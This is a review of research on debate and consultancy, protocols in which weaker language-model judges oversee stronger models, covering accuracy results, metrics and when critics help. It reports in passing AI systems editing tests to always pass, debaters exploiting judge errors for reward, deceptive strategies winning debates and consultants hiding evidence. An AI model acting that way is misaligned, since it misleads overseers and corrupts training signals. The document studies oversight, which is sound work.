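# Debate and consultancy with weak language-model judges: accuracy, calibration and the value of later rounds

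## Debate, consultancy and the weak judge

Debate and consultancy are procedures for judging the answers of an AI model that knows more or reasons better than its judge. In debate, two models argue against each other, and a judge then gives a verdict. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer, and the judge may ask it questions before deciding. Both are part of research on scalable oversight, the problem of how people, or weaker models acting for them, can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

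Such procedures are needed because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and training then favours the high-scoring ones. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another language model does the scoring. Both methods depend on a grader that can tell good work from bad. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if graders cannot separate true outputs from false ones, training teaches a model to sound truthful whether or not it is. Automatic graders have similar flaws. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of slightly misconfigured coding environments, where AI systems edit the test cases to always pass instead of solving the problem.

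Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate for tasks so hard that a person cannot recognise a good answer even after seeing it explained. Two agents receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, agents that train by playing against copies of themselves should learn that honesty wins, because an opponent can expose a falsehood. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation, and Alice proposes Alaska while Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument,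 through simpler and simpler facts, to a point that a person can check, rather than compare every destination. Irving and his co-authors also gave a complexity-theory argument that longer debates can settle harder questions, but they regarded the claim about lying as something to test in each setting.

In that proposal, the verdict is a training reward. After training, the agent can answer without a debate. Most later experiments omit the training and test whether a judge who reads a finished debate picks the right answer.

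### One question under four protocols

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote a set of questions about technologies that few laypeople know well. One question is whether US policy on supersonic aviation in the 1970s constrained an existing market or focused on exploratory research. Their dataset marks the first answer as correct. The judge is not given this label, and the four protocols differ in the help they offer the judge.

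Under direct answering, the judge sees the question and the two options and picks one without help from another model. Its performance is the baseline that any form of assistance has to improve on.

Under consultancy, the experimenter assigns the consultant one answer to defend, for instance "exploratory research". The consultant writes an argument, the judge reads it and may ask a question, and the consultant responds. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge chooses between the two options. The experimenter then repeats the session with the consultant defending the other answer, and averages the judge's accuracy over the two sessions. A judge who always believes the consultant therefore scores 50%. Michael and colleagues introduced this baseline as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a single expert the judge cannot trust argues for the wrong answer half of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation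 as Interactive Proof* (2026) also compares consultancy to everyday chatbot use, because a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge.

In two-sided debate, two debaters, usually copies of the same model, argue for different answers. Both see the question, the rules and the transcript so far. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also gave each debater a scratchpad that neither the opponent nor the judge could read. Their debates lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per speech. Consultants had 300 words per speech, so a judge read at most 900 words of transcript under either protocol. The judge stayed silent until the end and then picked an answer. The researchers also tried an interactive version, in which the judge could comment or ask for clarification after each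 round.

In proposer-critic debate, the proposer answers the question itself instead of being assigned one of two options to defend. It then argues for its answer, which may be wrong (for example, "exploratory research"). The critic assesses or attacks that answer. The judge sees the question, the answer and the critique, and decides whether the answer is correct rather than choosing between two candidates.

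The verdict can take several forms. A judge may name an answer and rate its confidence. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, sampled their judge eight times on each proposer-critic debate and used each debater's share of the votes as its reward. If six of the eight votes went to the proposer, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that published its first debate experiments in 2026, instead used the probability that a judge model assigned to the proposer winning, read from a single output token.

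### Who chooses the side, and who speaks first

The consultant and the two debaters above have assigned roles, meaning that the experimenter chooses which answer each one defends. With open roles, the model chooses. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared the two arrangements in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Their open consultant argued for the answer it would have given by itself. In open debate, one debater, the protagonist, did the same, and its opponent had to argue for the other side. To get the open-role results, the researchers reused the assigned-role transcripts in which the assigned answer matched the model's own.

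In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) went further by letting the critic agree with the proposer. By contrast, in Google DeepMind's 2026 training experiments, Kenton and Janzer's team rewarded the critic only for votes against the proposer. They tried a prompt that told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but in training the reward overrode the prompt.

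Assigning each debater an answer to defend ensures that the wrong answer has an advocate, which makes the test demanding and evenly balanced. It also forces models to defend claims they would not endorse. The 2024 DeepMind team noted that its debaters had been trained to be honest, which may have handicapped whichever one argued for the wrong answer.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes the contest between the two models. Instead, they look for the point their disagreement depends on, and either may adopt the other's answer. The judge then checks the agreed answer or, if the models still disagree, settles a narrower dispute.

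Judged debate also differs from multi-agent debate, a family of methods in which several models discuss a question in turn and then take a majority vote, with the aim of reaching a more accurate answer. In these methods, no weaker party has to decide whom to believe, so their success is poor evidence about supervision. Elasky and colleagues make the same distinction.

Speeches can be simultaneous or sequential. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used the simultaneous format, in which a debater sees only what the opponent said in earlier turns. In the sequential format, the second speaker also sees the first speaker's speech from the current round, and so has the last word. Carro and colleagues avoided sequential speeches because earlier work had found that they can bias a judge towards the second speaker. The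 evidence is mixed, since the 2024 DeepMind experiments found no significant difference in judge accuracy between the two formats. Michael's team combined the formats by having human debaters write their openings simultaneously and then take turns.

### The information gap and the capability gap

Experimenters can make a judge weak in two ways. The simpler way is to create an information gap by hiding something from the judge. Khan and colleagues used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The debaters could read the story and the judge could not. To keep the debaters from inventing evidence, the researchers used a tool that marked quotations as verified if they exactly matched the text, and instructed the judge in its prompt to trust only those. Apart from not seeing the story, the judge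 may be just as able as the debaters.

With a capability gap, the debaters and the judge see the same material, but the debaters are better at the task. Kenton and colleagues extended the research in this direction in 2024 with questions on mathematics, coding, logic and images. They reasoned that superhuman systems will differ from people in many abilities, not only in what they have read. Jiang and colleagues called information asymmetry a poor proxy for capability asymmetry. A judge who lacks a passage can often decide the question once a debater quotes it, but a quotation won't settle the question for a judge who cannot follow a proof.

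The capability gap varies a good deal, and a "weak judge" may be only a little behind the models it assesses. Elasky and colleagues measured the gap by having each model solve the tasks alone. On competitive-programming problems, one debater solved 73.7% and its judge 65.2%. On the abstract grid puzzles of the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, only 12.5%. Carro's team relied on public leaderboards to compare capability, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and judges that ranged from small open models to GPT-5.2. In the 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues, the model in training started slightly worse than its judge at mathematics but soon overtook it.

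### What counts as a round

A round usually means one exchange in which each participant speaks once. The first statement of a position is an opening, the first attack on it is a critique, and any later reply to an opponent is a rebuttal. Researchers also count rounds in other ways, so the word can cover quite different amounts of argument.

| Study | Shortest version the judge sees | What a further step adds |
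|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Two openings | One speech from each debater |
| Michael and colleagues | Two openings, after a first comment from the judge | A comment from the judge and one speech from each debater |
| Elasky and colleagues | An answer and the critic's opening | Rebuttal speeches from both sides |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | An answer alone | One speech: a critique, then a rebuttal |
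| Arcadia Alignment | An answer alone | One speech: a critique, then a rebuttal |

A three-round debate in the style of Khan's team has six speeches. The longest format in the 2026 training study has three: an answer, a critique and a rebuttal. The effect that study reports for "an additional debate round" is therefore the effect of adding the rebuttal.

The content of the first round matters even more than the number of speeches. If two debaters speak simultaneously and the debate stops after one round, the judge has read two openings and no reply to either. A proposer-critic debate that stops after one round already includes a critique of the answer. A finding that extra rounds make no difference therefore means that direct replies had no effect in the first format, but only that rebuttals after the critique had no effect in the second.

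Experiments also differ in who decides when to stop. Most experimenters fix the length in advance. In the human debates run by Michael's team, the judge could end the session at any point and received a small score penalty for each continuation, so the length reflected the judge's view of whether another exchange was worth having.

### Scoring the verdicts

Suppose a judge assesses 100 proposed answers, of which 70 are correct and 30 are wrong. The judge accepts 60 of the correct answers and rejects 20 of the wrong ones.

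Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right: (60 + 20) / 100 = 80%.

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers. The F1 for correct answers is twice the number the judge rightly accepted, divided by that same figure plus all the judge's errors, which gives 120 / (120 + 20) = 0.86. The F1 for wrong answers uses the number rightly rejected instead, which gives 40 / (40 + 20) = 0.67. Macro-F1 is therefore 0.76.

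The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the judge's yes/no verdicts and the truth, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It equals the product of the two counts of right verdicts minus the product of the two counts of errors, divided by the square root of the product of four totals: answers accepted, answers rejected, correct answers and wrong answers. If the judge accepts 60 correct answers, rejects 20 wrong ones and makes 10 errors of each kind, the MCC is (60 × 20 − 10 × 10) / √(70 × 30 × 70 × 30) = 0.52.

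Macro-F1 and MCC are useful because accuracy can hide a judge's failure to reject wrong answers. A judge that accepts all 100 answers still reaches 70% accuracy, but its macro-F1 is only 0.41 and its MCC is, by convention, 0. Accuracy is easy to interpret in two-sided debates with one right and one wrong option, where guessing gives 50%. It is harder to interpret in proposer-critic debate, where the share of correct answers depends on the proposer. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 for that reason, and because consultancy makes judges more inclined to agree with the proposer. Kenton and colleagues chose MCC for their 2026 study because it reflects both wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected, and is less sensitive than accuracy to an uneven mix of right and wrong answers. They used a falling MCC during training as their sign that a model was winning votes by exploiting the judge's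 errors.

Training studies also report proposer accuracy, the share of the proposer's own answers that are right. This measures the model being trained, and it can change differently from the judge's accuracy. Other measures, including the Brier score and selective accuracy, account for the judge's stated confidence.

### Language models in the judge's seat

The original proposal had a human judge, but it also suggested training models to predict human verdicts, because human time was likely to be too scarce for every debate. Later researchers use language models as judges mainly because they are cheap and fast. Kenton and colleagues made about five million model calls for their 2024 comparison. Khan's team needed over a thousand hours of annotators' time for its human judgements, and Michael and colleagues spent February to August 2023 collecting sessions from 19 people. Developers may also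 end up using a model as the judge. The 2026 DeepMind study used a smaller, weaker judge to imitate a future in which each generation of models helps to train the next.

Language models may be imperfect substitutes for human judges. Carro and colleagues compared human judges with a range of models on the same set of questions. Their five human experiments, four on debate and one on consultancy, involved 507 people. Among people who judged a debate alone and then answered the question it had addressed, accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading to 57.6% afterwards. Models that judged without any planted beliefs showed no consistent pattern. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. The models started much higher and had less room to improve, which makes their results hard to compare with those of the human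 judges. Models could also plausibly judge debates less well than their general ability would suggest. The 2024 DeepMind team suspected that developers tune models chiefly to answer questions directly, which leaves them with little practice at weighing one argument against another.

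## Judge accuracy when only the debaters can read the source text

Debate has most clearly helped model judges when the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot, and most of the evidence comes from one reading test, QuALITY (Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!). It consists of multiple-choice questions about long documents. Crowdworkers read a whole document and wrote questions, each with four possible answers. Other workers then tried the questions, some with unlimited time and some with only 45 seconds to look at the text. They also marked the "best distractor", the wrong answer most likely to tempt a reader.

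### A reading test for a judge without the story

Khan and colleagues selected questions that all the untimed readers answered correctly and judged clear and answerable, but that fewer than half of the hurried readers got right. They kept two of the four answers, the correct one and the best distractor, and assigned one to each debater. They used only science-fiction stories, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, because general knowledge is little help with the plot of an obscure short story.

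The judge sees the question, the two answers and whatever the debaters choose to reveal. In one sample argument, a debater claims that the narrator, J.F. Corrigan, distrusts a visitor named Ildwar Gorb, and quotes Corrigan's curt reply, "Good-by, Mr. Gorb." The quotation tool, which ignores punctuation and capitals, can verify the quotation, but not whether Corrigan still distrusts Gorb ten pages later. The judge depends on the other debater for that. Model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations, even though they were instructed to ignore them.

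The main experiments used GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models available, as debater, consultant and judge. To make the speeches more persuasive, the model wrote 16 versions of each one, and a second copy of the model, which could not see the story, picked the most convincing (best-of-16 sampling). Model judges tend to favour an answer because of its position on the page, so the judge assessed every transcript twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time.

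### The founding result with model debaters

Khan's team collected the main human judgements in December 2023 and January 2024. The table gives accuracy for the model judge and for human judges, who read debates between the same GPT-4-Turbo debaters. It also gives the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the share of the distance between an unaided judge and a judge with the story that a protocol closes:

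PGR = (accuracy under the protocol − unaided accuracy) / (accuracy with the story − unaided accuracy)

For the model judge in debate, this is (76 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) = 63%.

| What the judge has | GPT-4-Turbo judge | PGR | Human judges | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 13% | 78% | 62% |
| Debate | 76% | 63% | 88% | 97% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | 100% | 89% | 100% |

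The 89% in the last row comes from QuALITY's annotators, who answered a less strictly filtered set of questions. Khan's team expected people with the story to score at least 89% on the team's questions, so the human PGR figures are upper limits. With a ceiling of 92.5%, the human PGR for debate would be 86%.

Debate raised accuracy 28 percentage points above the unaided level for both model and human judges. Consultancy added 6 points for the model judge and 18 for human judges, so debate's lead over consultancy was 22 points with the model judge and 10 with humans. That lead depends partly on the quality of the consultant, since accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive. In debate, however, accuracy rose with persuasiveness. Khan's team ranked 20 versions of four models by how often they won debates, and judges were more accurate when the higher-ranked versions debated copies of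 themselves.

The model judge's scores in the table come from only 47 questions, so the 76% has a standard error of about six points. When the researchers repeated the comparison on 400 questions with several judge models, debate beat consultancy for every judge, and the best PGR was about 60%. The human result comes from 953 judgements by 21 people, who were also better calibrated in debate than in consultancy.

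Letting human judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy, and model judges did slightly worse when a model asked the questions. Taking the majority of three verdicts, however, raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy in debate by about 4 points, and adding a few solved examples to its prompt raised it by about 6. Some of the gap between 76% and 92.5% was therefore due to the judge rather than to anything missing from the debates.

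### Human debaters and GPT-4 debaters in 2023

The design came from Michael and colleagues, who used only human judges. Most of their debaters were also human, largely undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The researchers chose questions that took more than a sentence or two of the story to answer, so that a debater could rarely settle a question with one quotation. Each speech was limited to 750 characters, including at most 250 of quotation.

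Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). The researchers estimated a ceiling on accuracy of about 92.5% by asking debaters afterwards whether the official answer was really correct. Nearly all judges began close to 50/50, so debate closed roughly 80% of the gap between 50% and that ceiling, and consultancy closed 56%.

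When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies, not a significant difference. The transcripts suggest that GPT-4's weaknesses in both roles explain this. Per round, GPT-4 debaters revealed about a third as much new text from the story as human debaters, and 35% of the text they quoted had already been quoted, compared with 3% for people. Judges also rated them lower at answering their opponents' arguments. As a consultant, GPT-4 was poor at defending wrong answers, so judges caught it more often than they caught human consultants. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the team started collecting human debates in February 2023 but added consultancy in June and GPT-4 in July, and the group of participants changed over time.

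A few months later, Khan's team found a clear advantage for debate between models. The team's pilot studies make the two obvious explanations, a stronger model and best-of-16 sampling, less convincing. The first pilot, in November 2023, used a version of GPT-4 without that sampling, and human judges were already more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Across the pilots and the main test, accuracy in debates without judge questions stayed between 86% and 92%. Prompts and format may therefore matter as much as the model. However, the early pilots did not match the length of debates and consultancies, so longer transcripts may explain some of debate's lead. Large differences in debater quality do matter, since human judges did noticeably worse with debates between copies of Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo.

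### Hidden articles beyond science fiction

Because science-fiction stories are an odd basis for conclusions about supervision, Kenton and colleagues used three tasks with a hidden text in their 2024 comparison. The first was QuALITY, and the second was BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles. For the third, they took GPQA, a set of very hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and gave the debaters an expert's explanation of the correct answer. The debater with the wrong answer therefore has to argue from a document that contradicts that answer.

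Gemini 1.5 Pro was both the debater and the consultant, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. With the three tasks pooled, GPT-3.5 and the two Gemini judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy or direct answering. Gemma 7B, a small open model and the weakest judge, did no better with debate than with direct answering. A judge apparently needs a certain level of ability to benefit from a debate, even when the debate contains information the judge lacks.

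All four judges did best when they read the article themselves. Kenton's team concluded that even a weak model uses information best when it reads it directly rather than through debaters. So a supervisor who can give the judge the source should do so. Debate is useful when the judge cannot see the source or does not have time to read it all. Michael's team was considering sources too long to read in the time available when they noted that an average human debate revealed only 3.5% of the story.

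The three tasks differ in how much the judge needs the hidden text. Models probably know many of the facts in BoolQ from training, so a judge can sometimes answer without the article or the debate. A model is much less likely to know the plot of a QuALITY story, so QuALITY is a better test of an information gap between the debaters and the judge.

### Quotations without arguments

Khan's team tested how much the quotations contributed by running debates and consultancies in three versions: one where the models could only quote the story, one where they could argue but not use the quotation system, and the standard version, which allowed both. GPT-4-Turbo again played every role.

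The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because a model defending the wrong answer could lie freely. It was most accurate with verified quotations alone, and much less accurate when arguments were added, as in the standard version. This is probably because a debater defending the wrong answer can explain away a damaging passage or misrepresent a harmless one. A debater that can only quote has to find real passages that seem to support the wrong answer, and a story may contain few of them. The researchers kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find such transcripts more natural to read and they are closer to how people use language models.

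The results in this setting therefore depend heavily on the quotation tool. Khan's team acknowledged that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a story in which its answer was correct, and the judge could not find out. They suggested that other fields would need their own forms of evidence, such as simulators in mathematics or experimental data in physics. Kenton's team doubted that people supervising superhuman systems would have anything as dependable as an exact-match check. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) has a looser equivalent for factual claims. Its debaters are told that the judge "may have limited access to evidence" and are asked to give the source's web address with each piece of evidence they highlight. The judge still has to decide whether the source is right.

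### Retrieving evidence or judging arguments

The quotation experiment supports a serious objection to all of these results. A judge that can't read the story knows almost nothing about it, so any procedure that shows it relevant passages will raise its accuracy. Elasky and colleagues argued that some of the gains come from retrieving evidence rather than from better verification, since debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage. If they are right, a high score on QuALITY is little evidence that a weak judge can tell a sound argument from an unsound one.

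In Khan's experiments, 13 of the 16 human judges who returned a questionnaire said they relied mostly on quotations. The researchers read every debate that a human judge got wrong. In 67% of them, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations poorly, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. A logical error by the judge contributed to only 2%. Extra rounds did not raise model judges' accuracy in debate, and Kenton's team took this as a sign that pointing out an opponent's errors may not help on QuALITY.

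But getting more of the text to the judge cannot be the whole explanation. In Michael's experiment, human consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% against 3.5%), yet their judges were less accurate. The two protocols differ in who selects the passages. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer can leave out whatever contradicts it, and the judge has to guess that something is missing and ask for it. In Michael's human consultancies, 52% of the wrong verdicts involved key evidence that the judge failed to get from a dishonest consultant, compared with 74% in Khan's. In a debate, the opponent has read the same story and gains by quoting what the other side left out.

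Michael's team also proposed that a judge has some reason to believe a debater's claim, even without a quotation, if a well-informed opponent cannot refute it. That would explain how judges in debates managed with less evidence, but the team did not test this hypothesis separately.

When Khan's team gave identical transcripts to several judge models, the more capable judges recovered more of the gap in debate. Every judge saw the same quoted passages, so retrieval alone cannot explain the difference. But the more capable judges may have been better at understanding the quotations, and not necessarily at following a dispute.

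These experiments are good evidence that opposed debaters bring out facts that a single advocate would hide, which is part of the benefit claimed in the original proposal for debate. Because QuALITY seldom requires a judge to assess reasoning beyond its own ability, the experiments are weak evidence that a judge can do so, and the objection holds on that point.

### Replications and newer models

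The scores above come from models from 2023 and 2024, which are much less capable than those of late 2026. Later researchers have repeated parts of the comparison, but mostly without the consultancy baseline.

The closest replication, *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, also used an old model. Fleming ran Khan's published code with GPT-4 Turbo on 40 questions, without best-of-N sampling, for about $60. The judge was right on 40% of the questions unaided, 82.5% with debate and 85% with the story. With consultancy, its accuracy was 97.5% when the consultant argued for the correct answer and 32.5% when it argued for the wrong one. Fleming's table gives the average as 57.5%, but 52 right verdicts out of 80 is 65%. With so few questions, the 2.5-point difference between debate and reading the story means little. The 42.5-point gain from debate over direct answering is too large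 to be chance, and shows that the effect does not depend on selecting the most persuasive of 16 speeches.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested a wider range of judges. They modelled their debates on the 2024 experiments by Kenton's team and rated each model separately as a debater and as a judge. On QuALITY, more generally capable models were better judges, but general ability made little difference to their success as debaters. On BoolQ, neither rating changed much with ability. The QuALITY result fits the earlier finding that stronger judges get more from a debate, but it does not show whether those judges would have done as well with a consultant.

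Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, also studied the link between persuasive debaters and accurate judges. They used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, and improved the debaters by rewriting their prompts instead of training them. They started with 35 short strategies, such as "You use logical deduction to win debates". In each of 20 generations, they held tournaments on QuALITY questions, discarded the weaker half of the strategies and had a model write variations on the rest. In one run with the smallest model and 10 questions, a strategy's tournament rating correlated strongly with the judge's accuracy (r = 0.892).

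That agrees with Khan's finding, and Reedi's team obtained it without telling the judge about verified quotations. But the correlation covers all the strategies, including a family that the researchers deliberately kept bad. Such strategies lose debates and may also inform the judge poorly, which could account for some of the correlation. The winning strategies also didn't all look honest. In the example run that the researchers plotted, deceptive strategies overtook those based on rational argument in the last two generations.

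When Carro and colleagues reviewed the field in October 2026, they still relied on the 2023 and 2024 experiments for debate's advantage with a hidden text. Repeating those experiments with current models would require testing the unaided judge again, because the stories are in the public domain and, as Michael's team warned, a model judge might remember them from its training. GPT-4-Turbo probably did not, since it scored 48% without the story, about what guessing would give. If a newer judge scored well above 50% with only the question and answers, the experiment would no longer cleanly separate debaters who know the story from a judge who doesn't, and the judge's accuracy after a debate would come partly from memory.

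## Judge accuracy when the judge sees everything the debaters see

When the judge can read everything the debaters can, debate can help only by improving the judge's reasoning about that material or by bringing up facts the judge never learned. Results are much less consistent than on QuALITY, where debaters can reveal passages the judge cannot see. Judges are often more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but in many experiments they are no more accurate with debate than alone.

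### Six tasks without a hidden text

The broadest comparison is the one that Kenton and colleagues ran in 2024, with nine tasks and 128 questions from each. Three of the tasks had a hidden text. In the other six, the judge and the debaters saw the same material:

- MMLU, exam questions from many high-school and college subjects
- TruthfulQA, questions that tend to draw out popular misconceptions
- GPQA, the hard science questions, this time without the expert's explanation
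- GSM8K, grade-school mathematics problems
- PrOntoQA, logic exercises built from artificial premises such as "Fae is a cat"
- MMMU, college-level questions that include images

Every question had two options. For the multiple-choice tests, the researchers kept the correct answer and one wrong answer picked at random. For the mathematics problems, they had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 32 short programs per problem, ran them, and paired a program that gave the right result with one that did not. For the logic exercises, they made the false option by swapping "is" and "is not" in a correct chain of reasoning. A random wrong answer is probably easier to dismiss than the tempting ones that Khan's team chose for QuALITY, so a debate would have less room to improve the judge's accuracy.

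Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote all the arguments. Debates had three rounds of simultaneous speeches of up to 150 words, and for each speech the model picked the most persuasive of four drafts. On the five text-only tasks taken together, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Whether debate was also more accurate than direct answering depended on the judge.

| Judge | Ability compared with the debaters | Accuracy with debate compared with direct answering |
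|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Much weaker | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Weaker | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Weaker | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Same model | Lower |

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the image questions, and there debate and direct answering did not differ significantly (p = 0.11).

Kenton's team gave most weight to GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and there is no capability gap between a Gemini 1.5 Pro judge and the debaters. GPT-3.5 showed a small benefit from debate and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed none. The GPT-3.5 result is fragile, since its p-value of 0.037 would not be significant after a standard correction for testing four judges.

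The researchers also read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, half from PrOntoQA and half from TruthfulQA. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the winner's argument. On QuALITY, by contrast, faulty logic had contributed to very few of the human judges' mistakes. When the judge can see everything, its main weakness seems to be failing to use good arguments correctly, at least on logic. The TruthfulQA errors were more varied. In six of the 12, the question was ambiguous and the debater with the wrong answer had found an interpretation that supported it.

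Showing the judge six solved examples made no significant difference to its accuracy, and asking it to reason step by step before its verdict either lowered it or left it unchanged. Kenton and colleagues suspected that weaker judges that reason for themselves ignore the better reasoning in the debate.

Better debaters did not help much either, since a judge who can see the whole question depends less on what the debaters tell it. All five debaters did better when arguing for the correct answer, especially on the text-only tasks with no hidden text. But on those tasks this advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's skill, and judge accuracy varied little between debaters.

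Smaller experiments have given similar results. In one, seven models debated grade-school mathematics problems before four judges. Debate was slightly better than consultancy but not consistently better than direct answering, and more persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate. In another, GPT-4o debated questions from a harder version of MMLU. A GPT-3.5 judge that read these debates without having been trained on any did no better than a GPT-3.5 model trained to answer without them. But after training on debates about 500 questions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini both scored about 6 points higher than equivalent models trained on the same questions without debates. This supports the 2024 DeepMind team's suspicion that language models judge debates poorly because they lack practice.

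Engels and colleagues used TruthfulQA and PrOntoQA to study how judging improves with general ability, measured by rating on a public chat leaderboard. As on QuALITY, models with higher ratings were better judges but not more successful debaters. They estimated from their fitted curves for debate that a chain of overseers, each supervising a somewhat stronger model, would succeed 51.7% of the time across a gap of 400 rating points. The debaters encouragingly did not become harder to judge as they improved. But a stronger judge also knows more of the answers before the debate starts, so its higher score may have nothing to do with the debaters.

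### A critic who may agree

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported the clearest gains in this setting. They chose tasks where a program can check the answer, namely 976 competitive-programming problems and the 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. Under consultancy, the proposer defends its solution over two rounds of speeches. Under debate, a critic first states whether it agrees with the solution, and then both models speak.

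The researchers tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge from the same developer. In the table, each arrow runs from the consultancy result to the debate result. Wrong solutions accepted are shown as a share of all verdicts. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own, such as tracing the code or working out the grid rule again.

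| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct verdicts with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Grids | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 13.5% → 13.5% | 82% → 31% |
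| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3% → 14.9% | 67% → 53% |

Debate produced large, statistically significant gains for three pairs and no measurable gain for the other two. For those two, the data rule out only gains larger than about 3 to 5 points.

The gains came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. For the three successful pairs, debate cut the share of wrong solutions accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions rejected changed by less than 3 points. Accepting a wrong solution is the more harmful error in training because it rewards the model for bad work.

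Plain accuracy also rose, from about 80% to 88% for the large Qwen pair, 81% to 92% for Gemini and 70% to 81% for Opus. Accuracy is a useful check because macro-F1 depends partly on how readily a judge says yes, so a less agreeable judge might score higher without being more discerning. The gains also did not depend on comparing debate with a poor consultant. When the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening, its macro-F1 was 14 to 18.5 points higher than when it saw the solution alone. Most of debate's benefit was present before any rebuttals.

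### When a critic is useful

Elasky's team proposed two necessary conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

The first condition concerns recognising a correct solution rather than producing one. In both the large Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair, the debater solved about 9 percentage points more of the programming problems than its judge, but debate helped only the large Qwen judge. The critics in the gpt-oss and small Qwen pairs had almost nothing to add to what their judges could already work out. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at classifying solutions than a judge who saw the solution alone, and the small Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better.

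One programming problem shows how a critic can help the judge. The task is to build a tree with a given number of nodes, so that the sizes of all its subtrees add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected totals smaller than the number of nodes, but the smallest possible total is almost twice that number. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge traced the sample inputs, found no fault and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked it out again and made up its own test, with three nodes and a total of three. The program was wrong because the smallest total for three nodes is five.

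The gpt-oss-20B judge, by contrast, rejected a similar objection. A critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was zero, although it misstated what the program would print. The judge replied with a table in which it listed a special rule for zero that the program did not have, and it accepted the faulty program with 99% confidence.

The three successful judges checked the solution in at least 91% of their correct verdicts when a critic was present, and in at least 78% when there was none. The gpt-oss judge's checking rate dropped from 82% under consultancy to 31% in debate, and to 16% when it saw only the solution and the critic's opening. Across the same three conditions, the small Qwen judge's rate dropped from 67% to 53% to 25%. These two judges seem to have checked less because they had a second opinion. The percentages rely on labels that Claude Opus assigned and no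 person checked, so the exact values are uncertain, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain a drop as large as gpt-oss's.

The evidence for the two conditions is limited to five pairs. Both conditions held in three and neither held in two, so the experiments cannot show whether either condition is enough by itself. Both successful pairs on grids used leading commercial models, while every pair on code used open-weight ones, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the two conditions from that of general ability. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis and suggest measuring both conditions on a small set of labelled examples before relying on debate.

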